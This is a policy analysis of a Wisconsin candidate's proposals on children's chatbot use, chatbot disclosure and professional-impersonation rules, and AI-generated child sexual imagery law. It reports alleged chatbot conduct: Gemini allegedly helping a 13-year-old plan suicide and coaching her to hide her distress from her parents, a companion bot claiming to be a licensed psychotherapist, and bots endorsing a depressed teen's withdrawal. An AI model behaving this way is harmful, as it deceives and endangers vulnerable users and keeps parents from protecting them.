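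In the fall of 2025, 64% of American teenagers said they used chatbots, and about three in ten said they used them daily, according to Pew Research Center's *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (2025), a survey of 1,458 teens aged 13 to 17. Far more teens reported using chatbots for schoolwork (54%) than for casual conversation (16%) or for emotional support or advice (12%), according to *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), which is based on the same survey.

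Pew did not survey anyone under 13. The best American figures for younger children come from Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a March 2026 survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17. It found that 58% of 9- to 12-year-olds had used a chatbot. Among those who had used any kind of AI, 29% had used it to discuss their feelings or personal problems, and 35% to practice conversations or social skills. Since 81% of 9- to 12-year-olds had used AI, nearly a quarter of the whole age group had discussed their feelings or problems with it. But the survey's examples of chatbots were all general-purpose, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, so it reveals little about companion apps.

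The most useful survey on children's use of companion chatbots is Australian. *Talking to machines* (Herbert, Lister and colleagues, 2026) asked 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 which products they had used, then classed each product as an assistant or a companion based on how its company marketed it. This is close to the test of purpose in Crowley's plan. Among 10- to 12-year-olds, 64% had used an assistant and 6% had used a companion. Among teenagers, 87% had used an assistant and 10% had used a companion.

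Children also use AI for personal matters outside companion apps. In the same survey, half of the children who had used an assistant had used it for something personal or social, such as getting health advice or chatting about their interests. Younger children were more likely than teenagers to use AI tools just to hang out. Of the 10- to 12-year-olds who had used an assistant or companion, 21% had done this. That is at least 13% of all children that age, about twice the share who had ever used a companion app.

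These numbers have weaknesses. The researchers recruited children through their parents from an online panel, and some children may have hidden their use of companions. The data also come from Australia and may not hold in Wisconsin. But the gap between 64% and 6% is so wide that modest errors would not change the conclusion.

A much higher figure is cited in the American debate. Common Sense Media (2025) surveyed 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 and found that 72% had used AI companions, as Mackie reported. Most of the difference from the Australian figure probably comes from how the surveys define a companion. *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) notes that Common Sense Media's broad definition includes ChatGPT when a teenager uses it to talk about their day. Someone who cites the 72% to support a limit on Character.AI is therefore mostly counting the use of other products.

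How researchers recruit families also makes a big difference. Kim and colleagues found that 58% of 284 American children aged 11 to 15 had used dedicated companion platforms, but they recruited families through a crowdsourcing site for research. In their sample, 52% of parents had used companion apps, compared with 5% of parents in the Australian survey.

British figures are closer to Pew's. According to DIGIT, the communications regulator Ofcom found that 11% of 8- to 17-year-olds had used AI as someone to talk to or "as a friend." Some surveys do not show how many children use chatbots for companionship because they count every kind of chatbot together. For example, Thorn's *Young people are turning to AI after online harm* (2026) found that 67% of young people had used chatbots or companions.

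Some very young children use companion apps. In ABC15's *Children are asking AI chatbots for advice on sex and mental health*, the chief medical officer of Aura, which sells digital protection services to families, said the company's data showed children of eight and ten on these platforms. Aura's customers are not a random sample of parents, so its data can't show how common this is.

### Tests of what chatbots tell children

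Researchers have tested chatbots directly to see what they would say to a child in trouble, which surveys cannot show. Common Sense Media tested Character.AI, Nomi and Replika and concluded that companion chatbots posed "unacceptable risks" to anyone under 18. The apps readily produced sexual material, offensive stereotypes and advice that could be deadly if a user followed it.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which researchers gave chatbots scenarios about distressed teenagers. In one study, 90% of the companion and emotional-support chatbots endorsed a depressed adolescent's plan to withdraw from people and talk only to AI companions. Companion chatbots also often failed to recognize references to suicide.

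A test of this kind shows what a product can do when tested, but not how often real children get such answers. Companies also change their products often, and Character.AI has since closed its open-ended chats to everyone under 18. Still, encouraging a depressed teenager to stop talking to people is a serious failure for a companion chatbot.

The scenarios in that review concerned adolescents. For younger children, the closest evidence comes from toys. The Public Interest Research Group, a consumer organization, found that three out of four AI toys it tested would discuss sexually explicit material, according to The Week's *The dark side of how kids are using AI*. A talking teddy bear is more clearly a companion for a young child than most apps are, but Crowley's plan refers only to apps. New York's state Senate has addressed toys separately, passing a five-year moratorium on selling chatbot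 toys for small children in June 2026, Mackie reported.

Surveys differ widely on how many children have had bad experiences with chatbots. Nagata and colleagues cite a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. In the Australian survey, 6% of children who had used an assistant or companion reported harmful advice of any kind. Differences in wording, recruitment and ages probably explain much of the gap, and it would be unwise to base policy on either number alone.

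In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 17% of children who used chatbots had seen or been told something they felt was wrong for their age. Only a third of those children told a trusted adult about the most recent incident.

### Loneliness and distress

Children who use AI more are lonelier. In the 2026 Common Sense Media survey, 54% of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. Daily users also rated their happiness slightly lower, averaging 7.9 out of 10, compared with 8.5 for children who never used AI.

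The link between AI use and loneliness has at least three possible explanations. AI use might make children lonely, perhaps by taking up time they would have spent with friends. Lonely children might turn to AI because they have fewer people to talk to. Or something else might cause both, such as age, since older children use AI more and may be lonelier for unrelated reasons. A survey that asks each child once cannot separate these explanations, as Common Sense Media warned. Its measure of AI use also included homework tools and search summaries, and search summaries seem unlikely to make children lonely.

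Part of the link between distress and chatbot use probably arises because distressed children turn to chatbots. In the Australian survey, 17% of children with a diagnosed mental health condition had used a companion, compared with 7% of children without a disability or diagnosis. Trying a companion such as Character.AI once is unlikely to cause a mental health condition that leads to a diagnosis. Among British children, vulnerable ones were nearly three times as likely as others to use companion chatbots for friendship, according to The Decoder's *Vulnerable kids are nearly three times more likely to use companion AI*.

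Kim and colleagues tested how children respond to two styles of chatbot. Each child read two short conversations, in random order, in which a chatbot gave similar advice to a student whose group had ignored their ideas. In one, the chatbot talked like a friend, saying that it cared and would always be there. In the other, it was kind but said that AI has no feelings. Two-thirds of the children preferred the friendly version, 14% preferred the other, and the rest liked both equally. Children felt closer to the friendly chatbot and trusted it more, but did not find it significantly more helpful.

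Because every child read both versions, the experiment gives fairly strong evidence that friendly language itself creates a feeling of closeness. The experiment also found that children who preferred the friendly chatbot reported more anxiety than those who preferred the transparent one, and their parents rated their family relationships as worse. This correlation suggests that companion-style language appeals most to children who are already struggling. The experiment can't show whether using such a chatbot would help or hurt them, since the children only read transcripts and nobody followed up with them.

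Reddit posts give some idea of what dependence on chatbots looks like. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) sorted teen-relevant discussions into 53 topics, ranging from emotional support and rehearsing relationships to attachment, lost social life and trouble with schoolwork. These accounts are useful for deciding what to measure, but they don't show how common such problems are, because people who post about their relationship with a chatbot are not typical users.

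### Studies that follow users over time

Longitudinal studies measure the same people more than once, so they can at least show whether distress or heavy use came first. Nagata and colleagues found very few such studies of adolescents. The most relevant, *AI Technology panic* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2024), surveyed 3,843 Chinese adolescents in the spring and fall of 2022. Anxiety and depression in the spring predicted dependence on AI in the fall, but dependence in the spring did not predict worse anxiety or depression later. Using AI to escape problems or meet social needs accounted for part of the link between earlier distress and later dependence.

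This is evidence against the simplest claim, that chatbots make healthy children ill. The participants' average age was 13.2, and their ages varied enough that many were probably under 13. But the data predate ChatGPT's release and cover every kind of AI, including voice assistants. Asking Siri for the weather in 2022 is very different from talking to a Character.AI persona every night. Roughly a quarter of the original participants also dropped out between the surveys, and their levels of anxiety, depression and AI dependence differed from those of the participants who stayed.

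Studies of older students are no clearer. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* surveyed students three times. Feeling supported by a chatbot predicted less loneliness later, but also more social anxiety, which predicted more loneliness.

Randomized trials are better evidence, because chance decides who uses the chatbot. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial that assigned 183 people to either chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. This counts against the view that companions are inherently addictive, although nothing suggests that the participants were children.

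None of these is a longitudinal or randomized study of companion apps in children under 13. A randomized trial would be hard to run because few ethics boards would let researchers assign ten-year-olds to use a companion app, but researchers could survey the same children over a couple of years. Common Sense Media plans to repeat its survey with new groups of children each time, which will show trends in use but not how individual children change.

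### Evidence of benefit

The most impressive evidence of benefit is about schoolwork. Mackie cited a meta-analysis that pooled 51 studies in structured educational settings and found large improvements in learning performance and moderate gains in higher-order thinking. Mackie gave no ages for the students, so the result may not apply to fourth graders. The meta-analysis also measured learning, while Crowley's plan would limit chatbots that act as companions. The finding is a good reason to exclude AI math tutors from the definition of a companion app, but it has almost no bearing on whether a child should have an AI friend.

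Younger children can learn from AI too. Ying Xu of Harvard's Graduate School of Education, whom Mackie quoted, said that her own and others' research shows that children learn effectively from AI designed around learning principles. Few companion apps would claim to follow such principles.

There is less evidence of emotional benefit. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the research, found more randomized trials of therapeutic chatbots, which deliver set exercises, than of companions. It found fairly good support for the claim that therapeutic chatbots relieve symptoms in the short term, but only emerging evidence, at best, that companions relieve loneliness. According to the review, some groups of users do become dependent or withdraw from people, but nobody had yet measured these as causal effects across a population.

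Some young people report benefits from talking to chatbots. *What Parents Can See* (2026) describes earlier research in which 16- to 21-year-olds valued a mental health chatbot for being anonymous, always available and free of judgment. In Australia, 27% of teenagers who identified as gay, bisexual or otherwise sexually diverse had used a companion chatbot, compared with 8% of straight teenagers. The first group included only 96 people. Herbert and colleagues suggested that some of them may be looking for company they can't find offline. A ban for all minors would cut these teenagers off from companion chatbots, but Crowley's limit would not, because they were all at least 13.

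### What families allege in court

Juliana Peralta of Colorado was 13 when she started using AI chatbots, and she died by suicide within a year, according to McQue. Her parents are suing Character.AI, its cofounders and Google. According to Mackie, Juliana told a chatbot about her suicidal feelings 55 times, and it responded with pep talks and never directed her to crisis support. Mackie wrote in June 2026 that the Peraltas were among at least six families suing Character.AI, and reported no verdict in their case.

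The parents of another 13-year-old, whom court papers call "Emma," sued Google in California in the fall of 2026. Common Dreams reported that Emma found Gemini through a Google search and used it on a school Chromebook. Her family alleges that over several months Gemini told her she had severe psychological disorders, helped her plan her suicide, and coached her to hide her distress from them, and that it did not alert them or the school. By March 2026 she was allegedly exchanging thousands of messages a month with it and asked it how to stop. Emma did not attempt suicide.

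Google responded that its search engine has long shown hotline information to people who may be in crisis, and that its AI search features have the same protections. The suit is at an early stage. One claim relies on a California companion chatbot law that took effect in 2026, so the court may have to decide whether a general-purpose chatbot can count as a companion chatbot.

Egypt Independent reports that families have also sued OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot played a role in teenagers' suicides or mental health problems. OpenAI later said it would introduce parental controls and age restrictions.

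These cases are unusual because chat logs can show exactly what a child wrote and how the chatbot replied, though not what would have happened without the chatbot. A jury might reasonably hold a company responsible for failing to direct a suicidal child to help, even if nobody can prove that the chatbot caused the child's despair.

### Would Crowley's limit have covered these children?

Crowley's age limit would not have covered Juliana or Emma, because both were 13. The plan would cover the kind of chatbot Juliana used, but she was too old by a year or less. Emma's case also falls outside the plan because she used Gemini, a general-purpose chatbot. Adam Raine, who used ChatGPT, was likewise too old and using a general-purpose chatbot.

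The plan's ban on chatbots posing as licensed professionals might have helped Emma, since it would apply to any chatbot and to users of any age. But the ban, as Crowley's campaign worded it, may not cover a chatbot that tells a child she has a disorder without claiming to be a doctor.

Supporters of a limit at 13 can fairly reply that lawsuits are a poor guide to which ages face the most risk. Fewer young children use companion apps, so fewer will be harmed in ways that lead to lawsuits, even if each child who uses them faces a greater risk. There are some signs that younger users do face a greater risk. Kim and colleagues cited research in which children under 15 described chatbots as friends much like their human ones. In their own experiment, younger children trusted the friendly chatbot slightly more than older children did. The survey of 3,466 adolescents also found that younger respondents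 were more likely to say a chatbot had encouraged self-harm.

Children would also lose very little under the limit. Nobody has shown that companion apps benefit children under 13, and few children that age use one. Legislators don't need proof of harm to keep a ten-year-old away from a product with no demonstrated benefit, although they may need better evidence if a company challenges the law in court.

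In the Australian survey, 85% of parents whose child had used an assistant knew about it, but only 43% of parents whose child had used a companion did. This weakens Ambrose's argument that solutions should start with parents and parental controls, because parents are unlikely to set limits on an app they don't know their child has.

But the limit's small drawbacks also suggest that it would do little. If the Australian figures are a rough guide to Wisconsin, it would affect about one in sixteen children aged 10 to 12. It would not cover the assistants that most of them use, sometimes for the same kinds of conversation that others have with companions. The protection would also end as the danger grows. Chatbot use rises through the teenage years, and Nagata and colleagues put the peak age of onset for mental disorders at 14.5. Common Sense Media recommends that nobody under 18 use companions.

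Raising the age to 18 would have brought Juliana under the limit, but it would have covered Emma only if the law also applied to general-purpose chatbots. Nagata and colleagues argue for going beyond age restrictions, partly because children can get around age checks. They want minimum safety standards, including systems that detect a crisis and refer the user to mental health services. Ambrose, who opposes banning chatbots for minors, also wants policymakers to address conversations in which a child expresses suicidal thoughts.

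Crowley's 11-point plan does not include a crisis rule. A rule covering every chatbot and every minor would have applied to both 13-year-olds. Nebraska passed a law in 2026 that requires crisis protocols. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents Meta and Google, told Mackie that the law "strikes an appropriate balance."

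## Telling users they are talking to a machine, and barring chatbots from posing as professionals

Crowley's other two chatbot rules would require "clear disclosures" and bar chatbots from posing as licensed professionals. Both would apply to adults as well as children. The disclosure rule would be easy to write into law, but the evidence that it would protect anyone is weak. The ban on posing as professionals addresses a more serious problem and needs more careful drafting.

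### What a disclosure law has to settle

The campaign did not say what companies would have to disclose. Presumably it is that the chatbot is an AI. A drafter would also have to decide whether the notice appears once or repeatedly, whether adults get it, and whether it belongs in the chat or in the terms of service. ("Clear" suggests that the terms of service, which almost nobody reads, would not be enough.)

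New York has the simplest rule. Its 2025 law on AI companions requires a conspicuous notice at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours during it, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025). The notice must state, aloud or in writing, that the user is not communicating with a human. Companies choose the wording, and the rule covers users of every age. The opening notice need not appear more than once a day, so someone who talks to a companion ten times a day for 20 minutes each time might see it only in the first conversation.

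California's 2025 law, SB 243, requires a notice for all users only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human, according to LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025). An app that advertises an "AI girlfriend" could argue that it misleads nobody. The law firm Skadden noted in *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) that the law does not explain how to apply this test, and suggested that companies might want to disclose anyway because users can sue.

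SB 243 had stricter rules for users a company knew were minors. The company always had to tell them that they were talking to an AI and, at least every three hours, remind them that the chatbot was not human and that they should take a break. California's new law, SB 1119, deletes those duties. From July 1, 2027, companies must instead give children a notice in suitable language that is "reinforced periodically during extended interactions", according to the text on GovBuddy. The new law sets no interval. Its default settings end a child's session after one hour, so a three-hour interval would make little sense.

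SB 1119 takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to National Law Review, but the duty to give children the new notice starts six months later. Until then, California children would apparently have only the reasonable-person rule that applies to everyone. A Wisconsin bill that borrows from California's could repeat this gap if its drafters don't check the dates.

The two states also enforce their rules differently. In New York, only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Manatt's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. California lets anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. New York began with an open letter from Governor Hochul in November 2025 reminding AI companies of the law, and Attorney General Letitia James said she would not hesitate to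 hold them accountable, according to WSHU's *Hochul reminds tech companies about new law on AI chatbots* (2025).

### Whether knowing it is a machine changes anything

In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, Alex Bores, a New York Assembly member who supports reminders, said that people know a companion is an AI but start to treat it like a human. He said a reminder interrupts the process of developing feelings for it.

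There is good evidence that a label matters when people first meet a conversation partner. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomized studies with 492 participants, using an exercise designed to build relationships quickly. Participants received text replies written in advance by either a person or a language model. In emotionally engaging conversations, they felt closer to the model than to the human partners, but only when the researchers labeled the model as human. *When AI Says "I have been in similar situations"* (2026) cites a similar finding, that people find artificial empathy convincing until they learn its source.

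Someone who downloads a companion app, by contrast, already knows they are getting an AI friend. Linnea Laestadius of the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee and Celeste Campos-Castillo of Michigan State University made this argument in a February 2026 opinion paper, described in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. They cited multiple studies in which people knew their companions were chatbots and still became strongly attached to them. People may even confide in a chatbot because it is a machine, since it won't judge them or turn the whole school against them. Confiding deepens closeness, so reminding users that they are talking to a machine could strengthen the attachment that legislators want to weaken.

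Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also worry that reminders could hurt some users. An isolated person may feel more alone after reading that their one source of support isn't human. At the extreme, they warn, reminding a user that the companion doesn't exist in this reality could encourage suicide. One young person who died by suicide had written about wanting to join the chatbot in a final message. A single message can't show that reminders cause suicide, and the paper is an argument rather than an experiment. Still, the concern is a reason not to interrupt a distressed user with a notice merely because three hours have passed.

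An experiment supports the claim that people can become attached to something they know is a machine. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports the effects of varying how strongly an AI sought a relationship with its users. Relationship-seeking behavior increased every measure of attachment, including how much participants felt understood, relied on the AI and felt comfortable sharing personal information. The questions referred to "the AI", so participants presumably knew they were talking to a machine. Attachment was highest when the AI sought a relationship moderately, and it grew even as the conversations became less appealing.

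A law that changes how a companion chatbot behaves is likely to do more than one that only adds a notice. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, children felt less close to a chatbot that said AI has no feelings, but that chatbot also avoided talking like a friend, so the disclosure may not have caused the difference. *CompanionSim* (2026) cites evaluations in which boilerplate disclaimers often had limited effect in real use.

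A disclosure rule is still worth having, because it is cheap and prevents deception. Someone who gets a message from an AI character on a social media app may really not know what it is. But the rule would do little for a lonely 15-year-old who knows perfectly well that her companion is software. A better version would require a notice at the start and an honest answer whenever a user asks whether they are talking to a person. It would also let a company postpone a scheduled reminder while a user is in crisis. (Companies may object that any mandatory notice is compelled speech.)

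### When a chatbot is posing as a professional

The clearest violation of Crowley's ban would be a chatbot that tells a user it holds a license. A character whose profile says "therapist" but that never mentions a license is a harder case, because some users would treat it as fiction and others would come for therapy. A chatbot that explains the symptoms of depression without claiming a title isn't posing as a professional, and a ban that covered it would cut people off from ordinary health information.

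Wisconsin law may already cover a false claim to be licensed. Section 448.03 of the Wisconsin Statutes forbids people without a medical license from practicing medicine or claiming to be authorized to, and chapter 457 restricts titles such as professional counselor and marriage and family therapist. Legislators wrote these rules for human impostors, and the state cannot fine a chatbot, so it would have to argue that the company made the claim through its product. It is less clear whether the rules protect the word "therapist" on its own.

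The state's false advertising law, section 100.18, looks like a better fit. It applies to companies and forbids untrue, deceptive or misleading statements made to sell a product or service. But private individuals can sue under it only if they lost money, which someone harmed by a free app would struggle to show. In October 2026, eight other states sued OpenAI under broadly similar consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults, Boston 25 News reported.

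Lawsuits have not yet resolved how the law treats a chatbot's false credentials. The mother of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who died by suicide in 2024, alleged in her suit that a Character.AI chatbot had posed as a licensed psychotherapist. Google and Character.AI settled that case and others in January 2026, according to The Indian Express, so no jury decided the question.

### How other states have written the ban

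Illinois bans chatbots designed specifically to provide therapy and bars companies from marketing a chatbot as offering it. A Utah law signed in March 2025 is more permissive. It allows mental health chatbots but requires oversight by licensed professionals and regular testing, according to ITIF's *AI companions risk over regulation with state legislation* (2025), which favors this approach over broader restrictions. Crowley's ban would presumably also allow a supervised therapy tool, as long as it didn't pose as a therapist.

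Laws about therapy products don't cover the general-purpose chatbots that people often turn to when they are emotionally vulnerable, according to Data & Society's *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms*. Crowley's ban would cover these chatbots too.

It also covers more professions than most. Nevada and Tennessee also have laws on AI impersonating professionals. The law firm Dechert contrasted those laws and the Illinois law with a New York bill, S7263, that covers many professions. The bill would let people sue for damage done by a chatbot that impersonates certain licensed professionals. Companies would have to give a conspicuous notice that the user is dealing with an AI, but the notice would not protect them from liability. The bill reached the Senate floor in March 2026 and went to the Senate Rules Committee on June 5, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025).

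The GUARD Act in Congress would use disclosure for the same purpose. It would require companies to tell users that a chatbot is neither a human nor a licensed professional, according to congress.wiki (2025).

For children, the new laws in New York and California go further than a ban on false titles. New York's law prohibits any output implying that a chatbot has a "professional relationship" with a minor. California's law requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from trying to diagnose or treat a child, unless the chatbot is designed for that purpose and federally regulated as a medical device. The table compares these laws with a literal reading of Crowley's ban. "Covered" in the California column means a company must take reasonable measures to prevent the conduct.

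| What the chatbot does | Crowley's ban, all ages | New York, under 18 | California, under 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says it is a licensed psychologist | Barred | Barred | Covered, if it implies that it is human |
| Plays a "therapist" without mentioning a license | Probably barred | Barred | Probably covered, because it invites emotional reliance |
| Tells a user they have depression, without using a title | Allowed | Unclear | Covered |
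| Lists the symptoms of depression | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The row on diagnosis matters most because it describes what Emma's family alleges Gemini did. Wisconsin could add California's rule on diagnosis, at least for minors.

### One conversation under both rules

Suppose a man in Eau Claire opens a companion app and sees a notice that he is talking to an AI. He picks "Dr. Maya, therapist", a character another user created, and writes that he has barely slept since his divorce.

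Dr. Maya might reply that poor sleep is common after a divorce and that he should see a doctor if it continues. The reply itself would break neither rule, but the name and the label might break the ban on posing as a professional.

He then asks whether she is a real psychologist. If the chatbot replies that she has held a Wisconsin license for 15 years, it breaks the ban. The company could still argue that it met the disclosure rule, because the notice appeared when the man opened the app. A Wisconsin bill should follow S7263 on this point and specify that a notice does not excuse a false claim made later in the conversation.

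The chatbot might instead reply that it is an AI with no license, then tell him that he has major depression and should double his dose of sleeping pills. This reply would comply with both of Crowley's rules, but it is the most dangerous of the three.

### Who is liable for Dr. Maya

Crowley's wording bars "chatbots" from posing as professionals, so a bill would have to specify who is responsible when one does. The obvious candidates are the company that runs the app and the user who wrote the character.

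California's 2025 law puts the duties on whoever makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in the state, which would be the app's operator even if a stranger invented Dr. Maya. S7263 would apply to anyone who "owns, operates or deploys" the chatbot, which certainly includes the company and might also include a user who publishes a character for others.

New York's new law for minors also puts the duty on the company that provides the chatbot. It voids any clause in the company's terms of service that shifts liability for a violation to someone else, according to the text from the New York State Senate. Wisconsin would do well to copy this, because the person who typed "therapist" into a profile may be a teenager with no money and no control over the model, while the company can stop every character on its app from claiming a license.

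The answer is less obvious if the man created Dr. Maya for himself. He knows she is invented, and he may be writing a play or rehearsing for a first appointment with a real therapist. A strict ban would require the company to refuse. A narrower ban would let the chatbot play the part but require it to stop pretending if he sincerely asked about its qualifications or began to seek treatment.

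## AI-generated sexual images of children: Wisconsin law and the proposed penalties

Crowley's campaign promised to "close the loophole" for AI-generated sexual images of children, so that creating or sharing them would carry the same penalties as other child exploitation offenses. Both acts are already felonies in Wisconsin, but they carry lower penalties than creating or sharing recordings of real children. Possession is punished equally severely for both kinds of material. The campaign was probably referring to the lower penalties for creating and sharing, although it named no section of the statutes.

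### What the 2024 law covers

For decades, Wisconsin's ban on possessing CSAM, which its statutes call child pornography, applied only to recordings of an actual person under 18. The Legislature then added section 948.125, which took effect on March 29, 2024, and bans possessing virtual CSAM, meaning realistic sexual imagery of a child in which no actual child appears.

The section applies to a "depiction of a purported child," which *2023 Wisconsin Act 224* defines as an image that appears to show an actual child, whether or not it does. Prosecutors therefore don't have to identify a child or prove that one exists, which can be impossible when a generated image looks like a photograph.

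The material must also be obscene. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Miller v. California* (1973), sexual material is obscene if an average person applying community standards would find that the work as a whole appeals to a prurient interest, it shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and it lacks serious value. States may generally ban the sale and distribution of obscene material. They may ban sexual recordings of real children even if the recordings are not obscene.

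The section is titled "Possession of virtual child pornography," but it also covers anyone who receives, distributes or produces the material, or accesses it in order to view it. The person must have done so knowingly, and must know or have reason to know what the material shows.

Defense lawyers say the section is too broad. Ramirez (2026) reported in *Illinois man charged under Wisconsin AI child porn law* that one of them, Anthony Cotton of Waukesha, asked whether a person could go to prison for drawing a nude child very realistically. The section's limits address much of this objection. It covers photographs, films and digital images, so a pencil drawing seems to fall outside it. It also excludes cartoons, because they don't appear to depict an actual child, and serious art, because it isn't obscene.

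Violating the section is a Class D felony for an adult and a Class I felony, the lowest class, for an offender under 18. The other consequences resemble those for possessing a recording of a real child, according to *Possession of Virtual Child Pornography* (Otis, 2024), a memo for the state's Legislative Council. They include at least three years in prison, registration as a sex offender, and a surcharge of $500 for each image or copy.

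### Where the penalties differ

Two older sections cover recordings of real children. Section 948.05 punishes making or distributing the recordings, and section 948.12 punishes possessing or viewing them. The table compares both with the 2024 law.

| Section | Conduct | Adult offender | Maximum term | Minimum in prison | Offender under 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 948.05 | Making or distributing a recording of a real child | Class C felony | 40 years | 5 years | Class F felony, up to 12.5 years |
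| 948.12 | Possessing or viewing a recording of a real child | Class D felony | 25 years | 3 years | Class I felony, up to 3.5 years |
| 948.125 | Making, distributing, receiving, possessing or viewing obscene material that appears to show a child | Class D felony | 25 years | 3 years | Class I felony, up to 3.5 years |

The maximum terms include supervision after release. The minimums cover only prison time and do not apply to people who were under 18 at the time of the offense.

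Possession carries the same penalties whether or not the child is real. Making or distributing virtual CSAM also carries the possession penalty, but making or distributing a recording of a real child carries up to 15 more years and a higher minimum. "Loophole" is a strong word for this difference, and Carloni described the proposal more accurately as an increase in penalties.

The simplest bill would leave the definitions in section 948.125 alone and make production and distribution a Class C felony with a five-year minimum. Federal law already sets a five-year minimum for producing or distributing obscene images of this kind. A bill that added AI-generated images to section 948.05 would be riskier, because that section has no obscenity requirement and the Supreme Court has held that non-obscene virtual images are protected speech.

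### The deepfake law and the 2026 acts

Wisconsin also has a law on sexual deepfakes of real people of any age. Taking or distributing someone's nude photo without consent was already a felony, but the old law did not cover AI-generated images of real people, as Wisconsin Public Radio explained when the Senate passed the new bill. Governor Evers signed the bill in October 2025 as Act 34. The act makes it a crime to post, publish, distribute or exhibit a "synthetic intimate representation," according to Vernon Reporter's *Gov. Evers signs bipartisan bill to prohibit misuse of AI-generated images* (2025).

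Act 34 applies only if the person sharing the image intends to coerce, harass or intimidate the person shown, so it doesn't cover someone who makes a deepfake and keeps it. But because the law doesn't require obscenity or sexually explicit conduct, it can apply to a fake nude that falls outside section 948.125.

The campaign said this part of the plan builds on child-protection laws from 2026. One likely candidate is a law that lets victims of online sextortion sue the perpetrators for damages, which UpNorthNews listed among several child-safety bills that Evers signed that year. Other likely candidates are Assembly Bills 957, 958 and 964, which passed the state Senate on March 17. They support the Internet Crimes Against Children Task Force, partly by adding staff, according to the Wisconsin Department of Justice's *AG Kaul Issues Statement Following Senate Passage of Internet Crimes Against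 Children* (2026). Neither account suggests that these measures changed the sentences for AI-generated images.

### Real children, altered images and virtual CSAM

The law is clearest for recordings of real children. A person who films the abuse or shares the recording faces the Class C felony, and a person who keeps a copy faces the Class D felony. The First Amendment does not protect making, sharing or keeping these recordings, even at home. Crowley's proposal on AI-generated images would not change the law on them, although he also wants higher penalties for online predators generally.

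An altered image is a picture of a real, identifiable child that someone has made sexual with software. In January 2026, Waukesha County prosecutors charged a 20-year-old Illinois man with three counts of possession under section 948.125. They allege that he used AI and photos of a 15-year-old girl he knew to make sexually explicit images and videos. Investigators recovered 50 files from his phone. According to the complaint, he said he had kept them for himself.

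Prosecutors charged him with possession but also allege that he made the files. Under the plan's equal penalties, a production charge would be a Class C felony. Act 34 would not apply if he shared nothing.

Cotton told Ramirez that AI cases often have no victim and that this could conflict with a defendant's right to confront an accuser. That argument is weak for altered images, because the child in them is real. It isn't strong for virtual images either, because the Sixth Amendment lets defendants confront the witnesses against them and doesn't require every crime to have a victim.

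Wisconsin law also has a gap for altered images, which the campaign did not mention. The older sections cover recordings of a child engaged in sexually explicit conduct. The child in an altered image never engaged in any, so prosecutors must use section 948.125 and prove obscenity. Federal law does not require proof of obscenity for altered images of identifiable minors, and several federal appeals courts have upheld that approach. NetChoice (2026) promotes a model "Stop Deepfake CSAM Act" that would treat an image of a real child as child pornography even if AI generated the rest. Wisconsin could adopt that rule along with Crowley's penalties. The rule would probably help children whose classmates or neighbors misuse their photos more than a longer maximum sentence would.

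Virtual CSAM is the hardest case legally. In Fond du Lac County, a Taycheedah man faces nine counts of possessing it. A tip from Amazon's photo service led investigators to more than 13,000 files, according to WFRV (2025). Thousands were anime or artistic renderings, and a detective could not tell whether some of the others were AI-generated or showed real, unidentified victims, according to WTAQ.

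The defense moved to dismiss the nine counts in July 2025, arguing that the Constitution protects private possession of obscene material at home. The court later scheduled a hearing for January 30, 2026. Seven months after that date, a federal appeals court accepted much the same argument in another Wisconsin case.

### United States v. Anderegg

In October 2023, Meta reported that an Instagram user had sent what looked like AI-generated sexual images of children to a minor's account. Investigators traced the messages to Steven Anderegg, a software engineer. According to Circuit Judge Lee's opinion in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), the government alleges that he made hundreds of images with an AI image generator on his laptop. It concedes that none of the images in the charges depicts an actual child.

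Prosecutors charged Anderegg with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of minors, and with transferring such material to a child under 16. Chief Judge James Peterson of the federal court for western Wisconsin dismissed the possession charge and kept the other three. The government appealed, and on August 25, 2026, the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Wisconsin, Illinois and Indiana, affirmed the dismissal.

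The result depended on the combined effect of four Supreme Court decisions. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Court overturned the conviction of a man who had obscene films at home. It held that states could regulate obscenity elsewhere but could not ban private possession in the home.

The Court later treated images of real children differently. *New York v. Ferber* (1982) allowed states to ban the sale of CSAM even if it is not obscene, because making it harms a child and circulating it prolongs the harm. *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) extended this reasoning to possession at home. Ohio could punish a man for keeping sexual photographs of adolescents because the state was trying to protect the victims and destroy the market, whereas Georgia had been trying to protect a man's mind from what he watched.

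Congress extended the federal ban to virtual CSAM in 1996, but the Court struck down that provision in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). The Court reasoned that the justification in *Ferber* and *Osborne* did not apply because no child had been harmed in making the images, and that the ban covered material that was not obscene. Congress responded in 2003 with the provision that prosecutors later used against Anderegg. It covers only obscene images, whether or not the child depicted exists.

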